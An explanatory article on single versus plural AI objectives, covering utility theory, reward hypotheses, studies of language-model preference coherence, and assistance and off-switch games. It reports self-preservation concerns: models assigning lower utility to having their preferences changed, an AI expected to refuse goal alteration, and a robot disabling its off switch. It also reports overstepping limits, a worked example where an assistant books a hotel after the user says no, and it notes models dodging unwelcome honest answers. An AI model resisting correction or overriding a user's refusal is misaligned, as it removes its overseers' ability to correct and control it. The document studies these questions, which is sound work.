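# Should an AI pursue one objective or hold a spread of goals?

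## What it means to hold one goal or many

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a formal statement of what a system should achieve, usually a rule that assigns higher numbers to better actions or outcomes. Most systems that learn to act have exactly one such rule. For example, a chess program's rule scores a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and training adjusts the program to get the highest score it can. A single fixed rule of this kind is a point-valued objective.

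A designer can also build a system around a spread of goals. The system might assign probabilities to several candidate objectives because it does not know which is right. It might have one objective and vary its actions among many that serve it. Or it might keep several objectives without combining them into one score. Researchers in machine learning, decision theory and AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend) have argued for each design, and others have defended the single objective against all three. The arguments are easy to mix up because "a distribution over goals" can mean any of these designs.

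### The basic quantities

Much of the technical work comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a number in return. A rule called the reward function produces the number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that receives +1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. That rule is the thermostat's whole goal, so the heating bill doesn't affect its reward.

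A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. If the thermostat always turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, its policy is deterministic. If it instead turns the heater on with probability 0.8 at a given temperature, its policy is stochastic. Mathematicians write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model answering a single question, the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire reply, so the policy is a probability distribution over replies.

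Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. For example, a 30% chance of 10 and a 70% chance of 0 have an expected value of 3. A reinforcement learning agent normally maximises the expected value of its return, which is the total reward it collects over time. Later rewards often count for slightly less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86 at the start.

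Murphy treats this as an instance of maximising expected utility, an older principle from economics and decision theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard picture. Each outcome has a single number, its utility, which represents how much the agent prefers it, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The sizes of the numbers get their meaning from gambles. If tea has utility 1, water 0 and coffee 0.6, then coffee for certain is exactly as good as a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of water. A reward function typically scores single steps, whereas a utility function scores whole outcomes. In a problem with only one step, the two can be the same function.

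Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and the unit is the bit. A policy that picks between two actions at 50/50 has an entropy of 1 bit. At 90/10 the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and when one action is certain it is zero.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

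D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. From a 90/10 policy to a 50/50 policy it is 0.53 bits, and in the other direction it is 0.74 bits.

KL divergence has a practical job in the training of language models. Developers start from a model that can already write, the reference policy, and use reinforcement learning to raise its reward. To stop it from drifting too far they subtract a KL penalty, so that training maximises

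expected reward − β × D(policy‖reference policy),

where β sets the strength of the pull. Suppose the reference policy splits 50/50 between a reply with reward 1 and a reply with reward 0. A move to 90/10 lifts expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.05, and the move pays. With β at 1 the penalty is 0.53, the net score drops to 0.37, and the model would do better to stay where it was. (Software normally uses natural logarithms here, which only rescales β.)

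### Beliefs, behaviour and values

A spread in beliefs is reward uncertainty, where the system does not know which reward function is right and assigns a probability to each candidate. Suppose an assistant that summarises documents estimates from past requests that the client wants a single line with probability 0.7 and a full page with probability 0.3. If it has to guess, it may well send the single line every time. Its policy then has zero entropy, although its beliefs have an entropy of 0.88 bits. Its uncertainty about the length does not give it two values, because its only aim is to give the client what the client wants.

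An AI with a stochastic policy can vary its behaviour without any uncertainty about its goal. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request for code that reverses a Python list, which many different programs satisfy. If a model's only goal is to maximise a known reward function that gives 1 to every working program, it can choose among three working programs with probability one third each and lose no reward. Its policy then has an entropy of 1.58 bits.

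Choices can also vary when no options are tied. Alignment researchers often model people as "Boltzmann rational", which, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, means that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its expected utility. A "rationality parameter" sets how steeply it grows. At zero, the person chooses at random, and as the parameter rises towards infinity, the chance of taking the best option approaches 100%. At 1, a person facing options worth 1 and 0 takes the better one 73% of the time. So a single utility function is compatible with behavior ranging from random to completely consistent.

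A system has a spread in values when it has several goals and there is no uncertainty about any of them. A hospital program, for example, might score staff timetables on patients' waiting times and on nurses' rest. The current timetable scores 5 on waiting and 3 on rest, and a proposed one scores 3 and 5. The program switches only when a new timetable is at least as good on both and better on one, so it keeps the current timetable and would do so every time the same choice came up. The program has no rate of exchange between its two goals, but its choice involves no uncertainty or randomness.

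Whether goals can be traded off on a common scale matters more than how many there are. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to a scenario about the near future of AI, describes two ways a trained system could combine several goals. In a weighted compromise, the system weighs them against each other in all circumstances. In an "if-else" compromise, it pursues different goals in different circumstances. A weighted compromise with fixed weights is mathematically a single objective, because the weighted sum is itself a reward function. An if-else compromise can also be a single objective, since a reward function may take the circumstances as an input. A system can thus care about many things and still have an objective that gives each option a single score. Values are plural in the stricter sense only when no common scale ranks every option, which philosophers call incommensurability.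 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list vector-valued utilities, with one number per value and no total, among the ways to represent such cases.

A system that assigns 50% probability to each of two reward functions may do the same calculations as one that gives each of two goals half the weight, but the two should respond differently to evidence. If the client says "one line, please", the first system should shift its probabilities, while the second has no reason to change its weights.

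Even that test can leave doubtful cases. *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an AI that values water and, after some reflection, switches to making only heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one. The AI's goal may have changed, or it may have kept the same goal and revised its probabilities about which physical stuff the goal refers to. In another version, the AI decides to put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light water. Those percentages describe how the AI divides its resources, not its degrees of belief.

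Behaviour and values are just as easy to confuse, sometimes because preferences are defined by behaviour. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, a paper on agents that do not resist being switched off, counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. Experimenters can test this definition, and the paper is explicit that it uses "preference" only to describe behaviour. But by this definition, the code-writing model above lacks a preference among its three programs, although one reward function explains everything it does. The hospital program counts as preferring its current timetable, although it has no ranking of the two timetables. Whether an agent chooses randomly or steadily is therefore only weak evidence of whether it has plural values.

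A spread in one place can be used to produce a spread in another. For example, GX-Chen and colleagues wanted uncertainty about the reward to produce varied behaviour. They had to design a new training objective because ordinary training on a distribution of reward functions often collapses to "average, non-specialized behaviour".

### Three actions and two reward functions

The example of an assistant writing a summary for a client shows how the three places differ. The assistant can send a single line (action A), a full page (action B) or a paragraph (action C). Reward function R1 describes a client who wants brevity, and R2 describes one who wants detail.

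| Action | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: single line | 1 | 0 |
| B: full page | 0 | 1 |
| C: paragraph | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A policy here is three probabilities, p(A), p(B) and p(C), that add up to 1. Its expected reward is p(A) + 0.6 p(C) under R1 and p(B) + 0.6 p(C) under R2. Every policy corresponds to a point in a triangle, with the three deterministic policies at the corners and the even mixture in the centre. GX-Chen and colleagues plot their toy problems this way. In one of them, A and B both have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0, so C is a bad action. In the table above, C is a compromise that ranks second under both reward functions.

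If the spread is in beliefs, only one column is correct, and the assistant assigns probability q to R1 and 1 − q to R2. If the spread is in behaviour, the assistant gives at least two of the three actions a probability above zero, whether or not there is doubt about which column applies. If the spread is in values, both columns count, and no rule converts a point of R1 into points of R2. This could happen, for example, if the summary has two readers and the assistant has to serve both.

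### Distributional reinforcement learning

Distributional reinforcement learning, a well-established subject in the technical literature, is about the spread of returns an agent might receive, not a spread of goals. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent should model the whole distribution of its random return instead of only the expectation, which is the common approach. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains the appeal with two actions that have the same expected return but different spreads. For example, one action might return 5 for certain and the other 0 or 10 on a coin toss, so both have an expected return of 5. An agent must model the distribution to tell them apart, and a cautious designer may want it to avoid the coin toss.

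That example uses one reward function throughout, and the spread in returns comes from chance, which statisticians call aleatoric randomness. An agent can therefore model its returns in great detail and still have a point-valued objective. GX-Chen and colleagues contrast this kind of randomness with epistemic randomness, which comes from not knowing which reward function is right. The two can produce the same numbers on a single try. With even odds on R1 and R2, action A in the table scores 1 or 0, just as a coin toss might. The difference shows up over repeated tries. A hundred coin tosses score 1 about fifty times, whereas a hundred single-line summaries for the same client all score 1 or all score 0. The assistant could also find out beforehand which reward function is right by asking the client, but it couldn't find out how a fair coin will land by asking anyone.

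### Choice, changed conditions and exploration

Some people favour a single objective, while others favour uncertainty about the objective, varied behaviour or unmerged values. They disagree mainly on three questions. One is whether a system with a spread of goals ever acts differently from a system that maximises their average. If it never does, the designer could replace the spread with one reward function and lose nothing.

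Another point of dispute is what happens when conditions change after training. The reward in training is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and Lambert describes the learned rewards used for language models this way. A proxy may match the real aim on every case in the training data but differ from it on later cases. People disagree about which design does the least harm when that happens, and about whether a list of candidate goals helps if the right one is not on it.

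The remaining question is whether a system needs several goals to keep exploring, that is, trying actions whose results it does not yet know. An agent that learns from its own attempts gets no direct feedback on actions it never takes, and training on a single reward tends to make its behaviour less varied over time, so it may miss better actions. Keeping its behaviour varied is the direct remedy, but a system with one goal might be able to do that just as well as a system with several.

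## The case for a single objective

People who favour a single objective accept that an AI may have to care about many things at once. They argue that an agent which trades those things off consistently is already using a single scale, even if nobody wrote it down, and that inconsistent trade-offs would leave it worse off. They conclude that a designer may as well choose the scale deliberately.

### The expected-utility theorem

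The main mathematical support is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, the agent prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent between them.
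- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is a probability p at which it is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for every N and every p above zero.

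If the preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. The converse is also true. The zero and unit of U are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so replacing U with aU + b changes no decision as long as a is positive.

Continuity allows numbers such as the 0.6 for coffee in the earlier example to exist. Independence ensures that the value of a gamble is the average of its prizes' values, weighted by each prize's probability.

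The theorem only describes a pattern of choices, so it doesn't imply that the agent stores the numbers internally. Critics mostly attack completeness, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent need not rank every pair of options.

### What an inconsistent agent can lose

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, which violates transitivity. It starts with tea and will pay one cent to swap its drink for one it prefers. A trader gives it water for the tea and a cent, then coffee for the water and a cent, then tea for the coffee and a cent. The agent has its tea back but is three cents poorer, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost $3.

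A similar trick works against an agent that violates independence. Suppose the agent prefers L to M in a direct choice, but prefers a ticket that gives M on heads and N on tails to one that gives L on heads and N on tails. It starts with the L ticket and pays a cent to exchange it for the M ticket. If the coin lands heads, the agent receives M and pays another cent to swap it for L. If the coin lands tails, it receives N. Either way, it ends up with what its first ticket would have given it, minus one or two cents.

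One objection is that a sensible agent would foresee the trader's plan and refuse to trade. Defenders of the axioms can reply that such an agent has stopped acting on its cyclic preferences, which is what they wanted. A better objection is that the agent loses only if someone offers the trades. AI agents that handle purchases or negotiations are more likely to meet such a trader, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, mention this kind of exploitation among the security risks of unstable preferences.

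### Why randomising gains nothing

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward for each step. What happens next depends only on the current situation and the action. A standard result is that at least one optimal policy is deterministic if the numbers of situations and actions are finite and the agent knows the process, can see which situation it is in, and aims to maximise expected discounted reward.

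The reason is that an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. If three actions have values of 5, 3 and 1, a policy that picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected value of 3.6. Always taking the first action gives 5. In general,

Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) ≤ max Q(s, a),

where the sum and the maximum run over the available actions. The same holds in every situation, so an agent that always takes a best action does at least as well as any agent that randomises. When several actions tie for best, mixing them costs nothing, but it gains nothing either.

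The result depends on its conditions. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who notices. A robot with no memory and poor sensors may be unable to tell two corridors apart. If the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other, always turning the same way could trap it. An agent that doesn't yet know the rewards also has a reason to try different actions. The result is about the best behaviour in a known problem, so it isn't a reason to remove randomness during training.

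### Can one reward express every goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected running total of a single number.

The hypothesis is a stronger claim than the expected-utility theorem, which assigns one number to a whole course of events, because it also requires that number to be a sum of rewards received step by step. Suppose a robot should visit every floor of a building once a day. The reward for a visit depends on where the robot has already been, so the designer has to include a record of past visits in the robot's description of its situation.

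In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) went further and proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, learning and language. For example, a squirrel that maximises something as simple as its survival time has to recognise food and remember where it hid it. They acknowledged that agents can have several objectives but argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of them. They also preferred to study the general problem because solutions to specialised problems usually do not generalise.

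In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accepted that a single reward could account for some abilities, such as imitation, but objected to reducing every goal to one number. They pointed out that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose the two columns in the earlier table of summaries are two readers' scores, and the paragraph scores only 0.4 with both. For any weights that add up to 1, either the single line or the full page totals at least 0.5, while the paragraph totals 0.4. No weighting selects the paragraph, although a designer who wants both readers to get something every time would choose it.

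A different single number can solve this problem with weighted sums. If the assistant maximises the lower of the two readers' scores, the paragraph wins by 0.4 to 0. Vamplew and colleagues also noted that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain on the first objective outweighs every possible gain on the second. A hospital would have such an ordering if it would pay any sum for the smallest reduction in the risk of a death. These preferences violate the theorem's continuity assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But when the number of options is limited, a large enough weight on the first objective gives the same choices.

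Vamplew and colleagues' point about changing goals is harder to answer. A single reward of 7 doesn't show a robot how much came from speed and how much from safety. If its owner later decides that safety matters more, the robot has to relearn its behaviour. A robot that receives separate scores can recalculate and change its behaviour almost at once. Vamplew and colleagues added that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so methods for several rewards are more general. But a robot could record separate scores and still act on one total at any given time, so their argument is more about what an agent should learn from than about how it should choose.

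Researchers working on the reward hypothesis have since treated it as true only under certain conditions. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify exactly what goals must be like for it to hold, rather than simply affirm or refute it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

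### Would mixed goals settle into one?

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, expects the first minds that people build to have many conflicting drives and no clear goal. But he expects an AI to have resolved most of these conflicts by the time it is far more capable than humans, and to behave as if it had one particular goal.

The water-making AI from the previous section shows how this might happen. Suppose one part of the AI tries to make heavy water, another tries to make ordinary "light" water, and they control the AI on alternate days. If each part undoes the other's work, the AI makes little progress on either goal. Both parts could achieve more by agreeing on a fixed division, such as 90% of resources for heavy water and 10% for light. Or one part might permanently disable the other. In both cases, the conflict ends and the AI has a stable goal.

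A single utility function can produce a permanent 90/10 split, but not if it is a simple weighted sum. If a litre of heavy water were always worth 0.9, a litre of light water 0.1, and both cost the same, the AI would make only heavy water. If its utility were instead 0.9 ln(h) + 0.1 ln(l), where h and l are the amounts of heavy and light water, each extra litre of either would be worth less than the one before. The AI would then do best by splitting a fixed budget exactly 90/10.

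The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked in 2022 why anyone should assume that a very capable AI would have a fixed goal. People are capable and general thinkers, yet they revise their goals as they learn and reflect. To have a fixed goal, an AI would need a part that all its other thinking serves and never revises, and nostalgebraist saw no reason why intelligence should require one.

AI 2027's forecast offers a related reason for doubt. A company might maximise profit in normal times but switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck nearby. If it were weighing profit against relief all along, it would also donate to distant disasters or prepare for local ones. It does neither, so it misses cheap chances to do good. Reflection could fix this, but only if the company noticed the problem and wanted to change. Three forecasters put the chance that such if-else goals would feature prominently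 in a hypothetical near-future AI at 80%, 90% and 80%. Their figures for weighted compromises were 40%, 90% and 80%, and an AI could have both. These are only guesses, but they show that people who take Soares's kind of scenario seriously do not all expect a neat weighted sum.

The argument from reflection is most convincing when drives compete for the same resources and the system can see what it loses as a result. It is weaker when each drive operates in its own setting. The prediction of a single goal also risks being empty, because some utility function can describe almost any behaviour. It is informative only if it means that the AI's goal will be stable and reasonably simple. Even if Soares is right, the goal that emerges may not be one that anyone chose, and he expects that an AI at this stage will not let people alter it.

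### How coherent are language models?

Researchers have tested whether the choices of real models fit a single scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each one. Then they fitted a utility function. In their model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², so the probability of choosing x over y is

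P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as the gap grows.

Larger models were more consistent. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle like the one in the tea example, but fewer than 1% did for the largest models. The utility these models gave to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the theorem requires. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

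A model can value outcomes on a consistent scale and still have bad values. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their preferences had changed, which is worrying if developers need to correct them.

These answers were about hypothetical events. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two jobs, and then carry out their choice. In this study too, more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, so the trend doesn't depend on hypothetical questions alone. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

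Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences like those in *Utility Engineering* motivate models. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges compared the pieces without seeing the promised outcomes. Writing done for a highly preferred outcome beat writing done for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort. A ranking that predicts a model's choices may therefore have little influence on the rest of its behaviour.

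Other researchers doubt that there is one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that several consistent rankings can combine into an inconsistent one. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle, although each ranking is transitive.

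To look for this, they had seven open-weight models compare every pair of items from lists of 50. The models picked the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking plus equal random noise on every item, its choices should satisfy a strict condition. For example, if it chooses i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time, it must choose i over k at least 80% of the time. The models violated this condition far more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

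This does not directly contradict *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues counted only outright cycles, while the stricter test also counts preferences that run in the right direction but are too weak. Their model also lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so it can fail the stricter test even with a single ranking of means. But it can't produce an outright cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found some. One OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

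Several rankings don't necessarily mean several values either. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of about four rankings for half-lives, which have only one correct order. Competing rules of thumb could explain that better than several values could. The results also varied by model, and Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking on every task except jokes.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested trade-offs directly with a game in which a model could pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. In one version, picking 3 might also bring a penalty, such as deletion or reduced computing power, on a scale from 0 to 10. In another, picking 2 earned the model free time. A model that weighs both points and consequences should change its choice at some level. By the paper's criteria, only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed coherent trade-offs, and 26 showed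 no trade-off at all. But those 26 are weak evidence of incoherence, since a model that only maximizes points would pick 3 every time.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 30 attempts, its error is bias, whereas if its wrong answers are scattered, much of its error is variance. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests. Within one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The models date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's best. The measure also concerns mistakes on tasks with a set target, so a model with one clear goal could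 score as incoherent because it found the task hard.

All these measurements depend on how researchers ask questions. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed that narrow experiments and selective use of evidence can give an incomplete picture of the cultural values in language models. The evidence for growing coherence is strongest in forced choices between two options, where two teams using different designs both found it. There is much weaker evidence that models pursue one goal across everything they do.

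### An objective that people can read

Another argument for a single objective is practical and does not depend on what goals models develop by themselves. If developers write one objective down, other people can inspect it, test the system against it and argue that it is wrong. Suppose a hospital gives a diagnostic program three penalties: 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed illness and 0.5 for referring the case to a doctor. If the probability of illness is p, a diagnosis of "ill" has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and "not ill" has an expected penalty of 10p. The program should therefore answer "not ill" when p is below 5%, "ill" when it is above 50%, and refer everything in between. A doctor who thinks the 5% threshold is too high can propose a different penalty. A tester can give the program a case with a 20% risk and check that it refers the patient.

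In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues studied costs of this kind in four medical settings. They asked four language models for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision, then calculated which costs best explained the decisions. The fitted costs matched between 61% and 82% of each model's choices. The costs the models reported matched only 24% to 60%, so asking a model what it is aiming for is a poor substitute for giving it an explicit objective.

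But writing an objective down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. When Yamin and colleagues put specific costs in the prompt, the models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often too little or too much. The costs implied by GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases on its high reasoning setting and 25% on its minimal setting. The researchers could measure these errors because they had stated the target in numbers.

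Most written goals for AI systems are less precise. AI 2027 notes that even a thousand-page specification would leave important cases unclear, such as whether a white lie counts as dishonest or how much honesty matters compared with avoiding harm. Developers could also write down several objectives, or a list of candidate objectives with probabilities, and let people inspect those. But a single complete objective has a particular advantage: it ranks every pair of options, so a tester can always work out what the system should have done.

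## The case for uncertainty about the right objective

Writing down a single complete objective helps only if it is the right one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that designers have very little chance of getting it right outside laboratories and board games. He wants machines to treat the objective as unknown and look to people for evidence about it.

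### Russell's argument

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people supply an objective and a machine finds the best way to achieve it. His example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is social media systems that choose posts to maximise clicks. Their designers may have hoped that the systems would learn what people like, but a system can raise its score by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell thinks a badly chosen objective would be more dangerous in a more capable machine, because acquiring resources and stopping people from interfering would help the machine achieve a fixed objective.

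His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles for a different kind of machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. (A related method, inverse reward design, treats the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted.)

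In this design, the spread is in the machine's beliefs about what people prefer. If it ever learned those preferences completely, it would be a standard-model machine with the right objective.

Russell accepts that uncertainty about the objective changes nothing if the machine can never learn more. It might as well average the candidate reward functions and maximise the result. Uncertainty matters when the machine can get evidence, as the summary-writing assistant shows. If the assistant assigns a 70% probability to the client wanting brevity, a single line has an expected reward of 0.7, a paragraph 0.6 and a full page 0.3. Without more information, it should send the single line. If it can first ask the client without losing any reward, its expected reward rises to 1, because it will send whichever version the client wants. An assistant with only the averaged scores would have no reason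 to ask.

### Assistance games

Russell and his colleagues turned these principles into a mathematical model, the assistance game, which they first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function from a person's behaviour. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine act together, and the person may act differently in order to teach the machine. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game in these steps:

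1. Chance picks a starting situation and a goal θ, with known probabilities. The human sees θ, but the assistant does not.
2. The human and the assistant each choose an action. The human's choice can depend on θ. The assistant's can depend only on the situation and on what both have done so far.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the situation and a_H and a_R are the two actions.
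4. The situation changes, and both choose again.

The two players try to maximise their expected total reward, with the usual discount for later steps. The assistant learns about the goal from the human's actions by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | a_H) ∝ p(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ),

where π_H is the probability that a person with goal θ would act that way. Suppose the client asks whether the summary will cover costs. The assistant expects this question from 20% of clients who want brevity and 60% of those who want detail. Its probability for brevity then falls from 0.7 to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or 0.44. A single line is now worth 0.44, a full page 0.56 and a paragraph 0.6, so the assistant should switch to the paragraph if it can't ask anything else.

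The 20% and 60% come from a model of human behaviour, and an assistant with a bad model will draw the wrong conclusions. The game is also hard to solve. If researchers hold the human's behaviour fixed, it becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the situation, in this case the goal. Computing the best policy for such problems is usually impractical unless they are very small.

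### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-step assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot can carry out an action without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

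Russell illustrates the game with a hotel booking, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through the numbers. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes her utility from the booking is equally likely to be any value between −40 and 60. The average is 10, so booking outright beats doing nothing. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice's utility is positive and she approves, in which case it averages 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking outright.

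Now suppose Rob is more confident, with a belief uniform between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. The advantage equals the expected loss that Alice's refusals prevent, which is a 40% chance of losing an average of 20 in the first case and a 10% chance of losing an average of 5 in the second.

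Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general result for a rational human, meaning one who lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = min{Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

In the first hotel case, this is the smaller of 18 and 8. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The result depends on the human's decision carrying information. If lightning rather than Alice switched Rob off, waiting would never be better than Rob's best alternative.

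The reasoning resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It states that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent's decision:

Σ p(E) max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f],

where E on the left ranges over the possible pieces of evidence, E[f] is the expected utility of action f, and each maximum runs over the available actions. Whatever the agent learns, it can still take the action it would have taken anyway. It gains whenever some piece of evidence would lead it to a better choice. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. He also assumed that learning is free and changes neither the agent's options nor its utilities.

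If Rob's question annoyed Alice enough to lower her utility by 1 unit, Rob should still ask in the first case (17 against 10) but not in the second (39.5 against 40). The game treats Alice's answer as Rob's only source of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Critics call this problem "fully updated deference".

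### When people make mistakes

It is a strong assumption that people are perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

To study less extreme cases, they modelled a human who lets the robot go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/b)), where b measures how noisy the human's decisions are. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

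Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty about U and with how closely the human's decisions follow their interests. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human pressed the switch at random. If the robot is certain about U, the first term is zero, so the robot will defer only to a human who never errs.

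Neth worked out how few mistakes it can take. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because the line is bad or because she is deceiving herself. With the confident belief, asking is worth

40.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε.

The first term counts the hotels she likes and gets, and the second counts those she dislikes but approves by mistake. The total drops below 40, the value of booking outright, once ε exceeds about 1.2%. With the less confident belief, the same calculation gives a limit of 31% for ε.

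At an error rate of 2%, Rob would do best to book even after hearing "no". The refusal leaves only a 16% chance that Alice likes the hotel, but booking one she likes gains 45 utility on average and booking one she dislikes loses only 5, so booking still has an expected utility of 2.8. This is consistent with Good's theorem because Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, whereas deferring also requires him to obey her.

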